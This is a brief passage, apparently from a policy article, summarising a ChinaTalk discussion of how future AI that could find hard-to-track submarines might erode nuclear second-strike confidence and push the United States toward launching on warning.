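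AI could eventually weaken the case for waiting. ChinaTalk's discussion with Vaddi and McGuire also covers whether future systems might let an enemy find submarines that are now very hard to track. If that happened, the United States would have less reason to expect enough of its forces to survive an attack, and more reason to launch quickly on a warning.
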